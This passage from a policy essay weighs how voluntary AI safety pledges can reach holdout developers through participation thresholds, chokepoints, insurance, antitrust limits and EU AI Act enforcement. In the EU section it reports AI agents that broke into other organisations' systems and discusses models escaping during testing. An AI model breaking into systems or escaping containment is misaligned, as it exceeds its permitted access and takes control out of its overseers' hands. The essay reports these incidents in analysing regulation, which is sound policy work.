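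Weaker terms did not bring in every developer in 2026. Google, Meta and xAI stayed out of the Paris Call, which set no shared limits, but signed the Accord, which contains more definite steps. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord. Politics, timing and who sent the invitation may have mattered as much as how strict the terms were. Drafters who weaken a pledge to attract a particular company should first find out whether that company objects to its strictness.

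### Does a weak pledge lead to a law or delay one?

A weak first pledge can be useful even if it changes little immediately. It lets companies try different methods before anyone makes one compulsory, and it brings together people who may later need to warn each other about an incident. Four of the first White House signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has since published guidance on carrying out such commitments. A pledge may also outlast a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded, but nobody undid the companies' commitments.

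A weak pledge can also become a starting point for stricter rules. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trade agreements have deepened gradually in this way. Under the old world trade system, a country that broke the rules could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed that veto. Downs and colleagues think the deeper cuts would have been impossible without the stronger enforcement, so a weak agreement can become stricter, but probably not unless enforcement is strengthened too.

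Critics worry that a pledge gives false assurance and removes the pressure for a law. The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and King and Lenox found that it was still strongly committed to preventing outside intervention. In their earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation.

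A weak pledge can do more harm than good if it delays a law even briefly. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year, a weak pledge cuts this to 90, and a law would cut it to 50. Without the pledge, the law would arrive after three years. The pledge prevents 30 units of harm over those three years, but if it delays the law by one year, it allows an extra 40 units in the fourth year. If it instead brings the law forward by a year, because the text is ready and companies have practised complying, it prevents 70 units over the first three years.

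It is hard to tell which of these is happening in the United States. Congress was already at an impasse when the companies signed the Accord, so there may have been no law to delay.

The threat of a law can also make a pledge work better. The same draft describes a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson in which some firms cut their pollution even though others free ride, because they would lose more if the voluntary programme failed and strict regulation followed. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone can impose the code on the few that don't. The Accord keeps some of that pressure on companies by leaving room for a later law, but President Trump's opposition to federal legislation removes much of it.

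## How can holdouts be brought in or worked around?

Some holdouts will join once enough of their rivals have joined, or once they lose customers by staying out. For the others, the best remedies are a law that binds them whether or not they sign, and defences that don't depend on their cooperation. But no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Pledges that start only when enough developers join

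A developer may stay out because it expects the others to take precautions anyway. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could enforce. The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose ten developers can each take a precaution that costs 3.5 and gives every developer, including the one that pays, a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone pays 3.5 to gain 1, so none acts. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 3.5 and is 6.5 better off.

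Now suppose some of them form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. Three members would each gain 3 and give up 3.5 by acting, so they do nothing. Four members would each gain 4 and give up 3.5, so they act and each is 0.5 better off. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop and the leaver loses its 0.5, so all four stay. The six outsiders have no reason to join, because each gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member.

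The ten developers gain a total of 26 this way, compared with 65 if all of them acted. Cheaper precautions don't solve the problem. At a cost of 1.5, two members are enough to make a coalition worthwhile, so the other eight free-ride and the ten gain 17 out of a possible 85. In this model, everyone joins only when there is little to gain. At a cost of 9.5, for example, all ten join because a smaller coalition wouldn't be worthwhile, but they gain a total of only 5.

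A minimum participation clause makes a pledge binding on its signatories only once a stated number or share of developers has joined. The table shows what happens at a cost of 3.5 if exactly the required number sign.

| Signatures needed | Gain per signatory | Gain per holdout | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No holdouts | 65 |

If the pledge takes effect only if all ten developers sign, none of them can free-ride on the others. A developer that refuses also releases the other nine, so it gets nothing instead of 6.5.

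But the clause works only if the signatories would do nothing when too few join. If nine sign and the tenth refuses, the nine could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead. The tenth can expect this, and would then receive 9 without contributing. In this example, four is the largest coalition whose threat to do nothing is believable, because if one of the four refused, the other three would lose by going ahead.

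A high threshold also gives every developer a veto. If each of the ten is 95% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all ten sign is only 60%. The chance that at least nine sign is 91%, so allowing one holdout makes the pledge much more likely to take effect.

Conditional pledges suit precautions that are expensive and achieve little alone, such as a pause or the waiting period that Amodei has proposed. A developer that waits while its rivals race has a strong commercial reason to stop waiting, so its rivals will believe its threat to do so if they don't join. Conditional pledges are a poor fit for testing and containment, which protect people even if only one developer adopts them. If OpenAI stopped containing its models because Meta had not signed, people would lose that protection.

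The threshold should also depend on how much of the industry the signatories represent, as well as how many there are. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals. An AI pledge could similarly require signatures from developers that together own 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models, so that ten small companies could not bring it into force by themselves.

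### Persuading a few firms so that the rest follow

An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Investigators concluded that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was first carried on another airline's flight from Malta. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, uses this problem to study when one firm's precautions encourage another's.

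In one model of airline security, an airline has less reason to screen bags when others don't, because it may lose the plane anyway. Suppose there are five airlines and a bomb would cost the victim 100. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb in one of its own bags, and each other airline that doesn't screen adds a separate 10% chance through a transferred bag. Screening is worth 6.6 to an airline if none of the other four screens, 8.1 if two of them do, and 10 if all four do.

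If screening costs 7.5, none of the five airlines will start alone. But if a government or trade body subsidises two of them to start, screening becomes worth 8.1 to the other three, and they follow. Once all five screen, it is worth 10 to each, so the subsidy can end. If screening cost more than 10, no number of early joiners would make it worthwhile for the rest.

AI developers may be in a similar position if a serious accident at any one of them would turn the public against them all. In the earlier accident example, a careless developer has a 10% yearly risk of an accident and a careful one has a 1% risk. Taking care lowers a developer's risk of suffering a backlash by 5.9 percentage points if its four rivals are careless, since one of them may well cause a backlash anyway, and by 8.6 points if they are careful. Suppose care costs 7% of what a backlash would cost the company. Once two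 of the five developers are careful, care is worthwhile for the other three.

Tipping, in which enough developers join that the rest follow, suits containment and other measures against accidents that would hurt the whole industry, but it is much less promising for safeguards that annoy customers. If four image generators start refusing requests for sexual pictures of real people, the fifth may gain their disappointed users, so each new signatory gives the holdout another reason to stay out.

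The Montreal Protocol dealt with this kind of temptation by restricting trade. Its members agreed to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. Suppose there are ten equal countries, trade with each of the others is worth 1, and joining costs 3. A country that joins keeps its trade with members but loses its trade with non-members. If five others have joined, joining preserves trade worth 5 and gives up trade worth 4, a net gain of 1, which is less than the cost of joining. If seven others have joined, joining preserves 7 and gives up 2, a net gain of 5, which is more than the cost.

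Trade restrictions can discourage countries from joining at first, and then make it expensive to be one of the last countries outside. This is one reason to combine them with a minimum participation clause, as the Montreal Protocol did. Its members also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay the cost of complying. China and India joined over the next two years, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

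The Protocol is a treaty, however, and governments can ban imports of a product. Companies that sign an AI pledge have no such power over a holdout. The closest they can come is to enlist a business that the holdout depends on.

### Which chokepoints have imposed safety conditions?

By late 2026, some chokepoints (suppliers and platforms that many developers depend on) had set rules against particular harms. None of the chokepoints in the table is publicly known to require developers to join a general safety pledge.

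| Chokepoint | Conditions in force | Possible further condition |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output | Remove apps whose developers break a pledge |
| Model-hosting sites | Civitai, a site for sharing image models, bans models made to imitate real people | Test models for dangerous abilities before hosting them |
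| Chip suppliers | US export controls restrict sales by destination, not by a developer's safety record | Sell advanced chips only to developers that accept safety oversight |
| Cloud suppliers | Terms of use forbid illegal activity and attacks on others | Refuse large training runs without a risk assessment |
| Large buyers | Contracts set terms for the product being bought | Buy only from developers that keep a pledge |
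| Insurers | Some offer cover for AI agents that pass an audit, to companies that want it | Make insurance against catastrophes compulsory |

Civitai introduced its ban in May 2025 under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments. Payment companies can put pressure on a site that won't join voluntary commitments, because the site needs to be paid. But 404 Media reported that users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face within weeks. The ban made the models harder to find, but they remained available.

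Suppliers at a chokepoint can hold out too. If three cloud suppliers could each meet a developer's needs and only two demand safety tests, the developer can rent from the third. The least strict supplier then largely determines how well the tests work as a safeguard, just as the least strict developer does with voluntary commitments. A large developer with its own data centres, such as xAI, may not need any of the suppliers.

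Chips are the most promising chokepoint because few companies make the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes that governments let a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight, starting with a risk assessment before each frontier training run. An international agency would check national rules, and countries without adequate ones could not import the chips.

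The plan would suit dangerous training runs, which need huge, visible data centres. It would do little about a small model run on a home computer. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and says the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to do without it. Building these institutions could take decades.

Large buyers can press developers to add safeguards or to remove them. The new American policy on DNA screening uses research funding to reward suppliers that screen, and a government could similarly use its AI purchases to reward developers that adopt safeguards. But in early 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

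### What compulsory insurance could do

A mutual insurer effectively requires American nuclear operators to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but AI developers have no equivalent insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether insurers could discipline AI developers too. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI systems, although the company did not fund the research.

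Insurance creates its own moral hazard, because a company has less reason to prevent accidents that someone else will pay for. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour, leaving part of each loss with the company or refusing to insure it. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance is most likely to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already have reasons to avoid a product that hurts them.

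Compulsory insurance could also strengthen liability. In the earlier example, damages of 300 for a disaster deterred a developer from racing, but not if it could pay only 100. Suppose a law required the developer to insure against the full 300, and the insurer set premiums according to risk. If racing carried a 20% chance of disaster, the premium for racing would be at least 60, enough to make waiting the better choice. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, racing would cost nothing extra and the law would not deter it.

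Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover a few large companies for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would stop a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, since such an insurer would have little independence. Trout does not expect this to happen without government intervention. Under a voluntary scheme, a holdout could go without insurance.

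The insurance proposal suits containment and the security of model weights, where an insurer could inspect a company's precautions. This insurance is harder to price than insurance for nuclear plants because nobody has decades of data on frontier AI accidents. Also, no insurer can compensate people for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

### Joint pressure can break competition law

Developers might agree to stop buying from, selling to or working with a holdout. Under American law this could be an illegal boycott, even if the purpose is safety. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company whose gas heaters lacked a trade association's seal of approval claimed that gas companies had agreed not to supply gas for unapproved heaters, and that its competitors had influenced the association's tests. The US Supreme Court held that this agreement, if proved, would break the law.

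A supplier that decides alone whom to serve faces much less antitrust risk than a group that decides together. A cloud company can usually set its own safety condition for customers, and a second can later adopt the same one, provided the two have not agreed to do so. Independent experts and published tests would also make a common standard look less like a way for large companies to exclude a small one.

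Antitrust law also discourages developers from slowing down together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a pledge under which a developer tells its rivals when a model fails a safety test, and all of them pause until they have dealt with the danger. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to limit output, a standard example of what the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. Courts condemn some agreements automatically and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive in court, but that fear of a lawsuit is enough to deter companies.

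OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that worries about regulators may explain this limit. In December 2024, the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies less sure what it would allow.

Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of what a safety pledge might require. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and could be a model for sharing warnings about AI. Another law treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. Without any new law, developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

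These narrow exemptions are better than a general one, which leading developers could use to delay a smaller competitor's product, divide up customers or keep prices high in the name of safety. Someone outside the companies should therefore be able to verify the danger that justified a pause and decide when it has passed.

Retaliation is a further risk. A supplier that cuts off a holdout loses the holdout's business and may lose other customers who fear the same treatment. When governments apply the pressure, the holdout's own government may retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. A small country that depends on American trade may hesitate to enforce even a sound rule against an American holdout.

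### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best test so far of a voluntary pledge backed by law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

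Twenty-one organisations had signed the whole code by autumn 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had refused, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not signed either. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it still had to show by other means that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they supply its market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

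Under this arrangement, a holdout avoids the code's particular methods but not the underlying duties, and it is less certain that the regulator will accept its own methods. Signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Most of the large Western developers evidently thought signing was worthwhile.

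Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model removed from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier,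 informal questions.

The Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests for information, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or xAI was among them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were written on the assumption that a provider had either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the regulator now uses the code as its standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

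The first companies to come under public pressure were signatories. In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

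Signing the code therefore did not shield a company from questions about an accident. That is good for the public, but it makes signing less valuable to a company that hoped for less scrutiny. The cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If the Act does not apply until a company puts a model on the market, it may not cover the accidents that containment is meant to prevent.

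In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta published no test results to support this. Days later, Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, and kept Muse Wonder closed. The AI Act excuses providers of genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation they would otherwise owe the AI Office, unless a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption rewards this split between open and closed models. A holdout such as Meta can thus face the full rules for its closed model and lighter ones for an open model that it can no longer control.

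### How much pressure can the law apply?

The size of a fine matters less than the chance of having to pay it. If a developer saves 1% of its annual revenue by ignoring a duty, a fine of 3% of revenue deters it only if it expects more than a one-in-three chance of being fined. Removal from the market is a stronger threat. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU could lose that fifth, though European customers would also lose the product.

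The AI Office has few people to find violations. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). INPO had 400 in 2010. The two bodies do different work, but the comparison suggests that the office can't inspect many companies closely. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several safety groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups urge the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results.

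The AI Office has opened reporting channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build products on someone else's model. A report from an employee may be the best way to find a company that quietly breaks its promises. The office may also get more time to build a case. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to avoid a fine by delaying, but a fine that arrives years later does little for the people already harmed.

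Laws can also cover harms that a pledge leaves out. The Seoul commitments did not stop xAI's Grok from making sexual images of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such images without consent or generate sexual images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce existing ones. The Commission was already investigating the Grok images under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce serious risks. The new ban clarifies the AI provider's duty, but it will not by itself speed up an investigation.

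Holdouts can also fight a law in court. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision. Unlike a company that ignores a pledge, xAI has to persuade a court before it can safely disregard the law.

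Backing the pledge with a law works best for duties a regulator can check, such as reporting incidents, letting in outside evaluators and protecting model weights. It works less well for promises to use good judgement, because a company can usually argue that it did.

### Protection that does not need the holdout's help

Some defences, such as fixing software flaws, work no matter which model an attacker uses. In the earlier misuse example, all 100 attempts succeeded if everyone blocked by a safeguard switched to an equally capable unprotected model. If defenders had fixed the flaws that half of those attempts relied on, only 50 would have succeeded, even if the holdout changed nothing.

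DNA screening is a similar defence against biological misuse. A model without safeguards might explain how to assemble a dangerous virus, but the user may still need to order DNA from a supplier that checks orders. This check works regardless of which model gave the advice, but only if suppliers screen their orders, and many do not.

Cameras can also sign photographs without the holdout's help, but a newspaper that accepts only signed photographs will reject real ones from people whose cameras can't sign. Suppose it receives 1,000 real photographs and 20 fakes, and nobody can forge a signature. If 100 of the real photographs are signed, the newspaper rejects all 20 fakes but also 900 real photographs. If 900 are signed, it rejects only 100 real ones. Until most cameras sign photographs, the newspaper has to check unsigned ones in other ways.

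Fake sexual images are best dealt with by the platforms where they are shared. Repaired software and digitally signed photographs don't help the person depicted, since viewers may know that the image is fake and share it anyway. Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule applies no matter which generator made the image, but the victim has to find the image first, and others may already have saved copies.

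These defences shift the work from the developer that creates a risk to the people exposed to it. A large bank can pay for constant software repairs more easily than a village clinic. Developers and governments that want to work around a holdout therefore need to help the weakest defenders as well as the best-known ones.

### Developers abroad and models already downloaded

A foreign developer that wants European customers has a strong reason to comply with European law. One with no sales, staff or property in the EU can ignore a fine, and the EU can do little more than block its services. Uuk reports that the European Commission is seeking a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. That agreement would also depend on governments that may refuse to join. Controls on chips can reach further than fines because a developer needs chips wherever it is based. But they also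 give the excluded country a reason to make its own, so the controls may become less effective over time.

None of these remedies affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The AI Office can order the developer to stop offering the model, and a hosting site can delete its copy. But even if Meta signed the code tomorrow, anyone who had downloaded Muse Spark Open could keep using and altering it.

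Deleting the official copy can still reduce casual misuse, because fewer people will look for a model that is hard to find. It does little against a determined attacker who saved the file or knows where to get it.
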